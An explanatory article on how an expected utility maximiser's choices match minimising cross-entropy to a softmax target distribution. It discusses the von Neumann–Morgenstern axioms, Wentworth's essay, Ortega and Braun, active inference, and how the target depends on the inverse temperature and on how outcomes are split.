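# Utility maximisation as cross-entropy minimisation against a target distribution

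## Expected utility, entropy and code length

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. It assigns a number, the utility, to every possible outcome and ranks options by their average utility. In information theory, cross-entropy is the average length of a message when the sender describes one source with a code designed for another. For any utility function on a finite list of outcomes, a short calculation gives a probability distribution, called the target distribution, such that the option with the highest expected utility also has the lowest cross-entropy to the target.

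John Wentworth's online essay *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) presents this correspondence as an account of what optimisation is. In its example, a code assigns short strings to states of the world that contain a finished house and long strings to states that contain piles of lumber. A builder who builds the house therefore shortens the description of the world in that code. Wentworth proposes that all optimisation has this form. Assessing his proposal requires knowing what a utility function is and where code lengths come from.

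### Preferences over lotteries

Let x stand for an outcome, one of a finite list of mutually exclusive ways things might turn out. An option gives each outcome a probability p(x), and the agent's utility function gives it a number u(x). The expected utility of the option is the sum

Σ p(x) u(x)

over all outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the sum with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has utility 5, being wet has utility 0, and being dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain. Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

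If the three utilities change to 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. The theory therefore requires the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their ranking.

A lottery is a gamble with stated probabilities for its prizes. An agent's attitude to lotteries reveals how far apart the prizes lie on the agent's utility scale. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose this person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so if Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has utility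 3/4.

This procedure assumes that people value lotteries by their expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern removed that assumption in the 1940s. They started with only preferences among lotteries and identified four axioms that characterise the preferences consistent with maximising expected utility.

Completeness means that, faced with any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who would swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay to swap C back for A can end up with A again and less money.

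The continuity axiom says that if prospect B ranks between prospects A and C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. This excludes outcomes so bad that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking. Many people think death is such an outcome, and would refuse any gamble between dying and winning $10. The standard reply is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, and so accept a tiny chance of a fatal accident.

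The independence axiom gives expected utility its form as a sum with one term per outcome. Under this axiom, an agent who likes lottery B at least as much as lottery A must also like a mixture of B with any third lottery at least as much as the same mixture with A in place of B. What two options have in common should not affect the choice between them.

It is also the axiom that people most famously violate. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the standard case in the 1950s. In one version there are a hundred numbered tickets and two separate choices. The first choice is between $2400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2500 on 33 tickets, $2400 on 66 and nothing on the remaining one. Many people take the certain sum. The second choice is between $2400 on 34 tickets and $2500 on 33 tickets, with nothing otherwise. Here many of the same people take the $2500. For an expected utility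 maximiser the first answer implies, once the 66 tickets common to both sides cancel,

0.34 u($2400) > 0.33 u($2500) + 0.01 u($0),

and the second answer implies the opposite inequality. No utility function over sums of money fits both. Decision theorists disagree about whether Allais's choosers are making a mistake. For the correspondence with coding the consequence is the same either way: with no utility function to convert, there is no target distribution.

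Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that the agent ranks lotteries by Σ p(x) u(x). We construct u as in the holiday example, giving the worst outcome utility 0 and the best utility 1. By continuity, every other outcome x is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and the worst, and u(x) is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. By independence, we can replace each prize in any lottery with its matching lottery between best and worst. The result is a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, in which the chance of the best is Σ p(x) u(x). The agent prefers a larger chance of the best outcome, so it ranks lotteries by that sum.

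The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was a convention. Replacing u by au + b, where a is positive, changes the expected utility of every option from E to aE + b, so the ranking stays the same. This is called a positive affine transformation (many philosophers say "positive linear"). With a = 4 and b = 1, the three holidays have utilities 1, 4 and 5 instead of 0, 3/4 and 1, and Bangkok is still three quarters of the way up. The agent's indifference between Bangkok and a particular lottery fixes that ratio, so utilities changed in any other way would misrepresent the agent's preferences. The altered umbrella utilities did this by moving the middle outcome from halfway up the scale to a third of the way.

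The preferences determine u only up to a choice of zero and unit, so they give no meaning to a utility of 5 by itself. For the same reason, the theorem gives no basis for comparing one person's utilities with another's. Because the zero and unit are free, utilities can also be read as logarithms of probabilities.

The theorem also assumes that the probabilities in each lottery are given. Leonard Savage later derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences, but he needed stronger assumptions about what the agent can compare. Decision theorists also disagree about how to compute p for an action. Evidential decision theorists condition on the fact that the agent takes the action, while causal decision theorists consider only what the action would cause. Wentworth notes that his formulation accommodates both, since it needs only some distribution p for each option.

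### Code lengths as probabilities

A binary code assigns a string of 0s and 1s to each outcome. For a receiver to read a stream of such strings without separators, no string may be the beginning of another. Short strings are therefore scarce. Once "0" stands for one outcome, every other string must begin with 1, and half of the possible strings are gone. In general a string of ℓ bits uses up a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the supply. In a code with no waste these fractions add up to 1, just as probabilities do, so one can read them as a distribution q, with

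ℓ(x) = −log₂ q(x) bits.

We can also go from a distribution to a code. If outcomes occur with probabilities q(x), the code with the shortest average length gives outcome x about −log₂ q(x) bits. Common outcomes get short strings and rare ones get long strings, much as Morse code uses a single dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". With natural logarithms, the code length is −ln q(x), measured in nats, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. Switching units multiplies every length by the same positive number, so it doesn't affect comparisons between lengths.

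Suppose outcomes really occur with probabilities p. If the code suits p, the average length is the entropy of p:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x).

Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely. If the code suits some other distribution q, the average length is the cross-entropy:

H(p,q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x).

The difference between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, the average number of extra nats that the sender pays for using the wrong code:

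KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x)/q(x) ).

To see that these fit together, write −ln q(x) as −ln p(x) + ln( p(x)/q(x) ) and average both sides under p. The result is the identity

H(p,q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The extra code length, or divergence, is never negative. Since ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, the average of ln( q(x)/p(x) ) under p is at most Σ q(x) − Σ p(x), with both sums over the outcomes where p(x) > 0, which is at most 0. The divergence is zero only when p and q are the same.

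Suppose a source emits "a" three quarters of the time and "b" one quarter. The ideal code lengths are −log₂(3/4) ≈ 0.415 bits for "a" and exactly 2 bits for "b". A single letter cannot be sent in a fraction of a bit, but a sender can come close to the ideal average by encoding letters in groups. For example, a code for pairs can assign 0 to "aa", 10 to "ab", 110 to "ba" and 111 to "bb". This code averages 27/16 bits per pair, or about 0.844 bits per letter, compared with an entropy of 0.811. Longer groups bring the average closer to the entropy.

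The ideal code lengths for the uneven source average ½ × 0.415 + ½ × 2 ≈ 1.208 bits per letter when applied to a source that emits the two letters equally often. The entropy of the even source is 1 bit per letter, so the mismatch adds about 0.208 bits per letter. Using a code for the even source on the uneven one adds a different amount.

| Source | Code suits | Entropy of source (bits) | Cross-entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
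|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½, ½ | ¾, ¼ | 1.000 | 1.208 | 0.208 |
| ¾, ¼ | ½, ½ | 0.811 | 1.000 | 0.189 |

KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because it depends on the order of the two distributions. The first is the distribution that outcomes actually follow, and the average is taken over it. The second is the one the code is designed for. If p gives "b" probability one half and q gives it zero, KL(p‖q) is infinite, while KL(q‖p) is 1 bit. The order is easy to get wrong, and one reader of Wentworth's essay suspected that its KL term had the two distributions reversed.

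It matters just as much whether p or q varies. In machine learning, p is usually the data distribution, which is fixed, and training adjusts q. The entropy H(p) is then constant, so minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising KL divergence. In a choice among options, the target q is fixed and each option has its own p, so H(p) changes from option to option. Cross-entropy and KL divergence can then favour different options, and an agent that ranked options by KL divergence would violate the independence axiom.

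### An older use of the word

Much of the literature before the 1990s, and some after, uses "cross-entropy" for what is now called KL divergence. Shore and Johnson (1978), in *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, defined it as Σ q(x) log( q(x)/p(x) ), where p is a prior estimate and q is the distribution a reasoner adopts after learning new facts. They took the term from the statistician I. J. Good and listed several other names for the quantity, including "directed divergence" and "relative entropy". Under their "principle of minimum cross-entropy", the reasoner chooses the distribution that diverges least from the prior among those that fit the new facts. Their p and q are swapped relative to the notation above, since their q is the distribution that varies.

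Minimising cross-entropy in the older sense, where it means divergence, is a different problem from minimising it in the modern sense. If the reference distribution gives each of n outcomes probability 1/n, the divergence of p from it is ln n − H(p), so minimising the divergence makes p as spread out as possible. Shore and Johnson accordingly treated maximum entropy as the special case of their principle with a uniform prior. The modern cross-entropy of p to the same distribution is ln n for every p, so there is nothing to minimise. The modern meaning is the right one for the connection with utility, because an agent with equal utility for every outcome should be indifferent among all lotteries, as it is when cross-entropy is constant. Minimising the divergence would make the same agent prefer the most unpredictable lottery available.

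### Two averages of the same form

Expected utility is the average of u(x) under p, and cross-entropy is the average of −ln q(x) under the same p. Any code therefore defines a utility function, u(x) = ln q(x), which assigns higher utility to shorter descriptions. An arbitrary utility function can also be converted into a code using q(x) = exp(αu(x))/Z, where α is a positive number and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

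Wentworth thinks the translation is useful because it gives utility functions a built-in meaning beyond a preference ordering. He interprets an expected utility maximiser as "trying to make the world look like a particular model". He also hopes that information theory will be a firmer foundation for theories of agency than the usual arguments from consistent preference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rational choice uses the name "Reality Condition" for the premise that anyone who can be represented as having certain beliefs and utilities really has them. Several philosophers, including Jean Hampton and Lyle Zynda, reject this premise. The same preferences that fit an expected utility maximiser with coherent beliefs also fit an agent whose beliefs violate the laws of probability and who maximises something else, so a theorist needs some reason besides fit to prefer the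 first description. This caution also applies to describing an agent by a target distribution or a code length, because both are derived from the utility function by algebra, without any new observation of the agent.

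## Turning a utility function into a target distribution

The conversion starts from a complete list of the possible outcomes, with a utility for each. Choose a positive number α, the inverse temperature, and multiply every utility by it. Then exponentiate, which makes every number positive, and add up the results to get the normalising constant Z. Dividing by Z gives the target distribution,

q(x) = exp(αu(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(αu(x)),

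and taking logarithms gives each outcome its code length, −ln q(x).

Suppose there are three outcomes, A, B and C, with utilities 2, 1 and 0, and let α = 1. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, so Z = 11.107 and the target probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The code lengths are 0.408, 1.408 and 2.408 nats (0.588, 2.031 and 3.473 bits). The best outcome has the shortest code, and each unit of utility lost adds α nats, which is one nat here.

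### Why the two objectives agree

The proof takes three lines. Take logarithms of the definition of q, average both sides under p, and compare two options p and p′:

−ln q(x) = ln Z − αu(x)

H(p,q) = ln Z − αE_p[u]

H(p,q) < H(p′,q) exactly when E_p[u] > E_p′[u].

Here E_p[u] is the expected utility under p. The last line follows because ln Z and α are the same for every option and α is positive. Since the second line holds for each option separately, the result doesn't depend on which options are available. If two options differ by one unit of expected utility, their cross-entropies always differ by α nats.

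| Option | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected utility | Cross-entropy to target (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.408 |
| Lottery equal to the target | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.575 | 0.832 |
| B for certain | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1.408 |
| Even chance of A or C | ½, 0, ½ | 1 | 1.408 |
| C for certain | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 2.408 |

The lottery that copies the target exactly comes second, 0.425 behind the certainty of A on both measures (before rounding). A certain B scores the same as an even chance of A or C on both measures. A divergence minimiser would break that tie in favour of the less predictable lottery, the even chance of A or C.

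Setting u(x) = ln q(x) converts a target distribution back into a utility function. If q gives every outcome a positive probability, expected utility then equals −H(p,q). In the example, the utilities become −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408, which are the original 2, 1 and 0 minus 2.408. Subtracting the same constant from every utility doesn't change any choice, so converting a utility function to a target distribution and back preserves the preferences. If q gave some outcome zero probability, that outcome's utility would be minus infinity, which the continuity axiom excludes.

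A utility function can be converted into a probability distribution, but the two are not interchangeable. Ruthenis equated them in *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?* (2023), an essay on whether humanity's preferences could define a single goal, on the ground that exponentiation preserves the order of outcomes. A commenter replied that preserving order is not enough, because only positive affine transformations of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function preserve preferences over lotteries, and exponentiation is not one. Ruthenis conceded the point. In the example, if the target probabilities themselves served as utilities, B would sit 27 per cent of the way from C to A instead of halfway, and the agent would prefer the coin flip to B. The claim about cross-entropy still holds because cross-entropy uses the logarithm of the target probabilities, which undoes the exponential.

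### Where the idea comes from

Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, proved the conversion as their Theorem 2. They measured reward by the logarithm of a probability, so their rewards could never be positive, and they wanted to show that this cost nothing in generality. Their starting point is a countable list of outcomes, each with a number d for its desirability, and some upper limit on those numbers. For every positive α they define the reward as

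r(x) = αd(x) + β, with β = −ln Σ exp(αd(x)),

so their β is −ln Z. The proof checks that the exponentials of the rewards add up to 1 and that a more desirable outcome always has a higher reward. On a finite list nothing can go wrong, though on an infinite one the sum may diverge.

The probability of any set of outcomes is the sum of the exponentials for its members divided by the sum for all outcomes. In the running example, "A or B" has probability 0.910. The resulting distribution is the Gibbs measure of statistical physics, in which low-energy states are more probable. Desirability corresponds to negative energy and 1/α to temperature, which is why α is called the "inverse temperature".

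Theorem 2 covers only comparisons between single outcomes. It extends immediately to lotteries, because r is a positive affine transformation of d and so ranks lotteries in the same way. Cross-entropy appears later in the same paper, where Ortega and Braun study an agent interacting with an environment.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston writes preferences as probabilities for a different reason. His theory of the brain, active inference, has no separate place for a utility function, so goals have to enter as beliefs. The theory treats perception and action as two ways of avoiding surprise, where the surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under the agent's own model. *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013) models agents that expect to end up in the states they believe they should occupy, and act on this expectation. The utility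 of an outcome is the logarithm of its probability under the agent's model. The paper presents this scheme as a special case of a more general one by Ortega and Braun, which allows other utility functions. The agents in Friston's paper minimise a divergence, so they also value keeping their final state uncertain, and their choices can differ from those of an expected utility maximiser.

*A formal model of interpersonal inference*, a 2014 paper on active inference, makes the conversion explicitly. Its model sets the agent's prior beliefs about its final state by applying a softmax function to the returns of the possible states. Softmax exponentiates a list of numbers and normalises the results, so these beliefs are a target distribution. An agent in active inference seeks the outcomes it finds most plausible, and under these beliefs those outcomes are also the most valuable.

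The same literature also uses softmax to model noisy choice, where it gives the probability that a person takes each action. That model doesn't require a target distribution over outcomes. The agent in the conversion chooses without noise, always taking the option with the lowest cross-entropy.

Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, do the conversion in reverse. They start with a distribution over preferred observations and define utility as its logarithm, so all utilities are zero or negative, and they identify expected utility with negative cross-entropy. They also connect expected utility with the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading forecasters. A weather forecaster who announces probabilities q receives a score of ln q(x) when x happens. She can raise her average score by adjusting q to fit the weather, whereas an expected utility maximiser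 keeps q fixed and raises the average by changing how likely each outcome is.

Wentworth's algebra in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* is the same as Ortega and Braun's, including the constant β, but he wanted to explain something different. His house-building example comes from an essay by Alex Flint on what optimisation is. It illustrates robustness, since the builder would still end up with a house if someone moved the lumber ten feet to the left. Wentworth accordingly defines an optimiser as anything that takes a setting θ of some adjustable part of the world and returns a new setting θ′ with a shorter expected description, or one of the same length only if θ was already the best possible setting. This definition doesn't require an agent, so the successive states of a physical process would qualify if each shortened the expected description.

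Wentworth ended by guessing that "in all likelihood, Karl Friston has already said all this", and a reader posting as mattmacdermott later confirmed it in the comments. Friston's expected free energy, the quantity that agents in active inference minimise when they plan, has two parts, one of which is Wentworth's expected code length. Friston often builds the preference distribution by taking the softmax of a utility function, for instance for a simulated rat in a T-shaped maze. He had the idea before Wentworth but may not have been the first, since Ortega and Braun's theorem is four years older than Friston's *The anatomy of choice*.

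In December 2023 the idea reappeared in Ruthenis's *Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors (+ Radical Optimism on Agent Foundations)*, in terms of a "target" and a "real" distribution. Ruthenis used it to compare planning with inference. Someone reading a news article reasons backwards from the text to the events behind it, and a planner reasons backwards from a desired outcome to the actions that would cause it. If the desired outcome is a probability distribution, both tasks consist of tracing a distribution back through a network of causes. Ruthenis was unsure whether this was an insight into agency or only a helpful way of looking at it. One commenter warned that the wording suggests an agent trying to resemble its target, which would mean minimising the cross-entropy with its two arguments swapped.

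### Whose probabilities p are

The proof holds for any distribution p. In applications, p could be the agent's forecast, an outside observer's model, or the actual frequencies of outcomes, and these can differ.

In active inference, p is a forecast. Sweeney and colleagues compute it in two steps. The agent predicts which hidden state of the world an action would lead to, then what it would observe in that state. Friston and colleagues strictly separate the agent's model from the process that actually generates the observations. The model may even contain states that do not exist in the world, which they call "fictive".

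In Wentworth's set-up, p is an observer's model or a "God's-eye view", and q describes what the world is being optimised towards. When a reader took p and q to be the optimiser's own models of the world, he replied that neither is. This lets him apply the definition to systems that have no beliefs, such as the physical process above. It also means that two observers with different models could disagree about whether the same process is optimising.

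Evidential and causal decision theorists can both use his set-up, but they obtain p from a base model differently. Evidential theorists condition the model on the setting being θ, while causal theorists intervene to set it to θ without changing its causes.

The choice between them can change which option ranks highest. Suppose half the population has a disease, and 80 per cent of those with the disease take a pill, compared with 20 per cent of those without it. The pill raises the chance of being well next month from 0.2 to 0.4 for people with the disease, and from 0.8 to 0.9 for everyone else. In terms of the running example, being well is outcome A, being ill is outcome C, and B is impossible. For someone who doesn't know whether they have the disease, the numbers are as follows.

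| How p depends on the choice | Choice | Chance of being well | Expected utility | Cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning (evidential) | Take the pill | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.408 |
| Conditioning (evidential) | Leave it | 0.68 | 1.36 | 1.048 |
| Intervening (causal) | Take the pill | 0.65 | 1.30 | 1.108 |
| Intervening (causal) | Leave it | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.408 |

Conditioning on the choice favours not taking the pill, because taking it is a sign of having the disease, whereas intervening favours taking it, because the pill helps everyone. Defenders of evidential decision theory often reply that people in such cases already know how inclined they feel to take the pill, and that once they allow for this, taking it gives them no further evidence that they have the disease. Evidential and causal decision theorists both minimise cross-entropy to the same target, so converting utilities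 into a target distribution cannot settle their dispute.

The difference between an agent's forecast and the actual frequency of outcomes matters for any claim about how the agent affects the real world. Suppose an agent can choose between getting B for certain and a gamble between A and C. It believes the gamble gives A with probability 0.8, but A actually comes up only 30 per cent of the time.

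| Gamble between A and C | Expected utility | Cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| By the agent's forecast | 1.6 | 0.808 |
| By the actual frequencies | 0.6 | 1.808 |

B has an expected utility of 1 and a cross-entropy of 1.408, so the agent takes the gamble. This choice maximises expected utility and minimises cross-entropy under the agent's beliefs, but does neither under the actual frequencies. The conversion holds within each row of the table and fails only if we take the expected utility from one row and the cross-entropy from the other.

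Ruthenis's statement that maximising expected utility is minimising cross-entropy between the target and the real distribution therefore needs the further assumption that the agent's beliefs are accurate, though they don't have to be perfect. If a forecast puts a total probability of δ on the wrong outcomes, the cross-entropy it implies is off by at most αδ times the difference between the highest and lowest utility. In the example, δ is 0.5 and the utilities span 2, so the largest possible error is 1 nat, which is the error the agent makes. Moderate errors don't change the agent's choice when one option leads the others by a wide enough margin.

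### Utility as a cumulative distribution

Several other constructions also pair utilities with probabilities. The one in Abbas's *An Information Theory For Preferences* (2003) is the easiest to mistake for a target distribution, because it also produces non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Abbas orders the outcomes from worst to best, rescales their utilities to run from 0 to 1, and takes the differences between the utilities of neighbouring outcomes. For outcomes on a continuous scale, such as amounts of money, he instead uses the slope of the utility curve, which he calls the "utility density". Utility itself takes the place of a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of a result at or below each point.

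In the running example, the rescaled utilities of C, B and A are 0, ½ and 1, so the two steps between neighbouring outcomes are both ½. The target instead gives each of the three outcomes a probability, and these are far from equal, at 0.090 for C, 0.245 for B and 0.665 for A.

The two also have different uses. Abbas wants to fill in utilities that a decision maker has not stated. If he knows only how someone ranks five prospects, he chooses the utility steps with the greatest entropy. These are equal, so the utilities are 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. For money between two fixed amounts, the same rule gives a straight line, the utility function of someone indifferent to risk. At the other extreme, the density with the least entropy describes a person who cares only whether the result reaches some level of aspiration. Abbas's construction also lets us interpret expected utility without codes or description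 lengths. If someone draws a threshold at random, using the steps as probabilities, the expected utility of an option is the probability that its outcome reaches the threshold.

### The Jeffrey–Bolker rotation

In the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, with mathematics by Ethan Bolker, agents rank events by how good it would be to learn that they are true. Each event has a probability P and a utility V. If A and B are mutually exclusive, the utility of "A or B" is the average of their utilities weighted by their probabilities. The product Q = PV is useful because, like P, it adds up when such events are combined. The ranking depends only on the ratio Q/P.

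This leaves more freedom than the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory. Suppose an agent assigns A, B and C probabilities P of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, along with their usual utilities. Replacing P with P + Q, rescaled to sum to 1, gives a second description of the same agent.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability P | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Utility V | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Product Q = PV | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| New probability, (P + Q)/1.7 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.294 |
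| New utility, Q/(P + Q) | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0 |

The new utility of every event, including combinations such as "A or C", is V/(1 + V). This rises with V, so the agent ranks events as before, even though its beliefs and utilities have both changed. On a plot of events with coordinates P and Q, the change is a shear. Rotations of the plot can also preserve the ranking, which is why the transformation is usually called the Jeffrey–Bolker rotation. B has moved from halfway up the utility scale to three quarters of the way up. That would change the preferences of an agent that ranks arbitrary lotteries, but Jeffrey's agents rank only events under their own beliefs.

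Commenting on *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, Adele Lopez suggested that Wentworth's result explains the rotation intuitively, since both allow a belief to be read as a utility and the reverse. Alex Mennen objected that the rotation multiplies the agent's probabilities by utility, while Wentworth turns utility into a distribution without using the agent's beliefs. Mennen is right, because different starting beliefs would change the new probabilities in the table but leave the target at 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Wentworth's conversion also leaves p unchanged, whereas the rotation is meant to show that p can change. The two constructions also treat combined events differently. Jeffrey's utility for "A or B" lies between the utilities of A and B, while the code length of "A or B" under the target is 0.094 nats, shorter than that of either outcome.

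### Betting markets

A theorem in economics links maximising expected utility to minimising relative entropy, or KL divergence. *Duality Between Maximization of Expected Utility and Minimization of Relative Entropy* (Nau, Jose and Winkler, 2009) describes a bettor with fixed beliefs p who trades in a market whose prices imply probabilities q. The bettor chooses how much money to receive in each state of the world. Her utility is a function of money, and the function's curvature reflects her aversion to risk.

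Suppose she thinks a coin has a 3/4 chance of landing heads, the market offers even odds, and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth. Her best bet multiplies her wealth by p/q in each case, which is 1.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. Her expected gain in utility is

¾ ln 1.5 + ¼ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.131,

and this is exactly KL(p‖q), the 0.189 bits of the earlier coding example converted to nats.

Real markets have different prices for buyers and sellers, so they imply a range of probabilities. If the prices are consistent with any probability of heads between 0.5 and 0.6, the bettor has to buy at 0.6, and her best expected gain falls to 0.050, which is the divergence from her beliefs to the nearest distribution in the range. In general, Nau and colleagues show that finding the bettor's best portfolio and finding the nearest market distribution are dual problems with the same optimal value.

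Here p is fixed and the minimisation runs over q, the opposite of the arrangement for an agent with a target. A larger divergence also benefits the bettor, who profits from disagreeing with the market. The kind of divergence depends on her attitude to risk. Logarithmic utility corresponds to KL(p‖q), while exponential utility corresponds to the reversed KL(q‖p), or to an increasing function of it if the bettor consumes everything in a single period. The conversion uses cross-entropy for every utility function on a finite list, and only the target changes.

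## Choosing the scale and the list of outcomes

Converting a utility function into a target distribution requires two inputs that the agent's preferences don't determine: the inverse temperature α and a list that divides everything that might happen into separate outcomes. Changing either one can move most of the target's probability from one outcome to another without changing any of the agent's choices.

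### The inverse temperature

In the running example, A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0. With α = 0.1, the target is almost even, at (0.367, 0.332, 0.301). With α = 5, nearly all the probability is on A, at (0.993, 0.007, 0.00005). Cross-entropy to either target still ranks lotteries the same way expected utility does.

| Option | Expected utility | Cross-entropy, α = 0.1 (nats) | α = 1 | α = 5 |
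|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 2 | 1.002 | 0.408 | 0.007 |
| 60% chance of A, otherwise C | 1.2 | 1.082 | 1.208 | 4.007 |
| B for certain | 1 | 1.102 | 1.408 | 5.007 |
| C for certain | 0 | 1.202 | 2.408 | 10.007 |

A larger α widens the gaps between options but keeps their proportions. In every column, the gap between A and C is twice the gap between A and B. The target loses information about the agent's preferences only at the extremes. At α = 0 the target is uniform, so every lottery has a cross-entropy of ln 3. As α grows without limit, the probabilities of B and C both go to zero, so the limiting target no longer shows which of them the agent prefers.

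Changing α is equivalent to raising every target probability to the same positive power and rescaling. Squaring the target for α = 1 gives (0.867, 0.117, 0.016), the target for α = 2. Wentworth notes that this never changes behaviour. For a given list of outcomes, the targets related in this way are the only ones that fit the agent, because its utility function is unique up to a positive affine transformation. We therefore can't learn anything about the agent from the target probability of 0.665 for A alone. The preferences determine only the relative sizes of the gaps between log-probabilities. Here ln(q(A)/q(B)) equals ln(q(B)/q(C)) at every α, because B's utility is halfway between those of A and C.

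The same constant is harmless when one starts from probabilities. Ortega and Braun do this, and prove that any reward satisfying their three requirements must be k ln q(x), with k positive. Changing k changes only the unit of reward, since the probabilities are fixed, and they set k to 1 by convention. Someone who starts from utilities has no fixed probabilities, so a particular α needs a justification from outside the preferences. The choice of α matters for anyone who counts bits or builds an agent that tries to match its target.

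### Splitting an outcome

Suppose C comes in 100 variants that differ only in a detail the agent does not care about, such as the last two digits of a serial number. If the list includes each variant separately, then at α = 1 the normalising constant rises from 11.1 to 110.1. The target assigns probability 0.067 to A, 0.025 to B and 0.009 to each variant of C, so the variants together have 91 per cent of the probability. The agent's choices do not change, because every code length grows by the same 2.294 nats.

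A is still the most probable single outcome, but it outweighs all the variants of C combined only when exp(2α) exceeds 100, which requires α above about 2.3. At α = 5 the variants together have only 0.4 per cent of the probability. Depending on α, the target for the same agent and the same list can therefore put most of its probability on bad outcomes or almost none.

Preferences for variety make the effect large. In a comment on *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, Sonata Green imagined wanting a wall with as many pigeonholes as possible. Up to a point, more holes can be arranged in more ways, so the desirable walls seem to need longer descriptions than a smooth one. Wentworth replied that the code can assign long strings to walls with holes and even longer strings to smooth ones.

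His reply works, but the resulting target depends heavily on what counts as an outcome. For example, if a wall has 100 places for a hole and utility is the number of holes, the agent most prefers all 100. If each complete layout is an outcome, the target at α = 1 puts a hole in each place independently with probability 0.731, for an average of 73 holes. If the outcomes are instead the possible numbers of holes, from 0 to 100, the average is 99.4.

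Merging outcomes after the conversion causes a different problem. Like "A or B" in the comparison with Jeffrey's theory, a merged event has a shorter code than any of its parts. After the split, each variant of C has a code length of 4.701 nats and A has 2.701, but the event "some variant of C" has 0.096. Treating 0.096 as the event's value would suggest that the agent prefers C to A, when the agent regards "some variant of C" as exactly as bad as each variant. Cross-entropy gives the right ranking only when the average runs over the individual outcomes used to build the target.

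A set of weights can undo the split. Let m(x) be the weight of outcome x, and define the target as

q(x) = m(x) exp(αu(x)) / Z.

If each variant of C has weight 1/100 and the other outcomes have weight 1, the target returns to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. These weights are the reference measure m, and the earlier formula is the case where they are all equal. Code lengths must then be relative to the weights, as −ln( q(x)/m(x) ). Using plain −ln q(x) would add 4.605 nats to the code length of every variant of C, which has the same effect as lowering its utility by that much. The agent would then no longer be indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C.

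### Outcomes on a continuum

When outcomes form a continuum, such as positions on a line, the target is a probability density and Z is an integral. Suppose an agent wants a quantity x to be as close to zero as possible and has utility u(x) = −x²/2. At α = 1 the target is exp(−x²/2)/√(2π), the standard normal distribution.

Another analyst might record the same quantity as y = exp(x), which is always positive. The utility becomes −(ln y)²/2, and exponentiating it and normalising over y gives another target. To compare the two, we translate the second back into x. A small step dy corresponds to exp(x) dx, so the density in x is proportional to

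exp(−x²/2 + x), which is proportional to exp(−(x − 1)²/2).

This second target is a normal distribution centred on 1. The agent's favourite value is 0 in both cases, but the first target gives x a 50 per cent chance of being positive and the second gives it 84 per cent.

The discrepancy again comes from splitting outcomes. If we cut the y-axis into cells of equal width and treat each cell as an outcome, the stretch from x = 0 to x = 1 covers y = 1 to y = 2.72, while the stretch from x = −1 to x = 0 covers only y = 0.37 to y = 1. The higher stretch therefore contains 2.7 times as many cells, and the target gives it correspondingly more probability.

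Both analysts still predict the same choices if each sticks to one coordinate, because both cross-entropies equal half the expected square of x plus a constant. The predictions change if someone builds the target in x, converts it correctly into a density over y, and then averages −ln of that density. The conversion multiplies the density by 1/y, which adds x to the code length. The agent then appears to minimise the average of x²/2 + x, and so to aim for x = −1 instead of x = 0.

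Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, dealt with the same fault in the entropy formula. The obvious continuous version, −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx, changes its value with the coordinate. Jaynes went back to a discrete list of points, let the points become ever denser, and arrived at

−∫ p(x) ln( p(x)/m(x) ) dx,

where m(x) is proportional to the density of the points. A change of coordinate multiplies p and m by the same factor, which cancels. Maximising this entropy while holding the average of a function f constant gives p(x) = m(x) exp(λf(x))/Z, the same form as a target distribution with reference measure m.

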